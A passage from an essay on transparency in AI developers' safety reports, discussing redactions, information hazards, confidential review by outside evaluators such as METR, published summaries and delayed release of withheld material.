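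Such a claim is more credible if the company will show the evidence to people who cannot use it to build models. Anthropic showed it to METR but not to the Commons committee. It may have feared a leak, which each additional reader makes more likely. It could have reduced that risk by letting one technical adviser read the report for the committee under a confidentiality agreement.

Companies could also label each redaction with its main reason. Reasons easily blur together. The Forum's guidance, for example, cites misuse, attention and commercial value together as grounds for keeping training data private. Readers would react very differently to a report with 40 redactions if the company had made 35 of them to protect trade secrets than if it had made 35 to stop people from building weapons.

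### Do information hazards explain the gaps?

Ho and Berg accept that companies leave out some details for fear of helping attackers, but doubt that this explains every omission. System cards also omit details that seem harmless, such as the maximum score on the scale used in Anthropic's trial of Opus 4, whether testers tried hard enough to get a model's best performance, and who did the red-teaming. Ho and Berg found similar gaps in outside evaluations, some of which covered several models without naming them.

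Reed and colleagues' findings support this doubt. If companies omitted only hazardous details, they would tend to omit the same ones. Instead, Google DeepMind published margins of error for its virology test but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI published human scores but no margins of error. The danger of publishing either kind of number is unlikely to depend on which company publishes it.

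McCaslin and colleagues note that companies write these reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams working under intense pressure. Some gaps are probably oversights rather than attempts to mislead, and a checklist would fix those with little effort.

Developers' best reply is that the public does not need to see everything if qualified outsiders can. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and conclusions. In October, a team from METR began to receive access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

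Sharing details only with evaluators who have special access is a good answer for material such as elicitation methods, which can help an attacker and which experts disagree about publishing. It does not explain why a company would leave out the maximum score on a test, because that number does not need such protection.

### Confidential review and published summaries

METR's work is the best evidence that confidential review can be useful. Its staff could warn the public that a threshold might be closer than the published August risk report suggested, and they could do so only because they had read the private version.

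The objection to confidential review is that it replaces trust in the company with trust in the reviewer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people cannot develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Companies do not make standard claims about this risk that an auditor could confirm or reject, so a reviewer has to form an opinion. Other researchers can learn from that opinion or correct it only if they can see what it is based on.

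Her argument applies strongly to METR's assessment, which depended on how to interpret ambiguous evidence. It applies less to the virology test in the example above, because a third party could rerun the 120 questions, confirm the score of 62 percent and check that the prompts were good. Confidential review works best when everyone knows the method and only the data are secret.

A second reviewer would help, but both reviewers would depend on what the company chose to show them, so they would tend to miss the same errors. If each had a 20 percent chance of missing a serious error, both would miss it only 4 percent of the time if their misses were independent, and more often if they relied on the same information.

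Published summaries reach far more people and take little work to produce. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which lets readers see how much of the argument is hidden. But a company's own summary can mislead readers without stating anything false, as the August report may have done. A reviewer who has read the full version could guard against this by stating whether the summary represents it fairly.

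Companies could also set a date for releasing what they withhold. The Forum already suggests this for vulnerabilities, and it would suit commercial secrets even better, because training methods go out of date quickly. The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment might be valuable to a rival today but worth very little in two years, when researchers could still use it to check whether METR was right.
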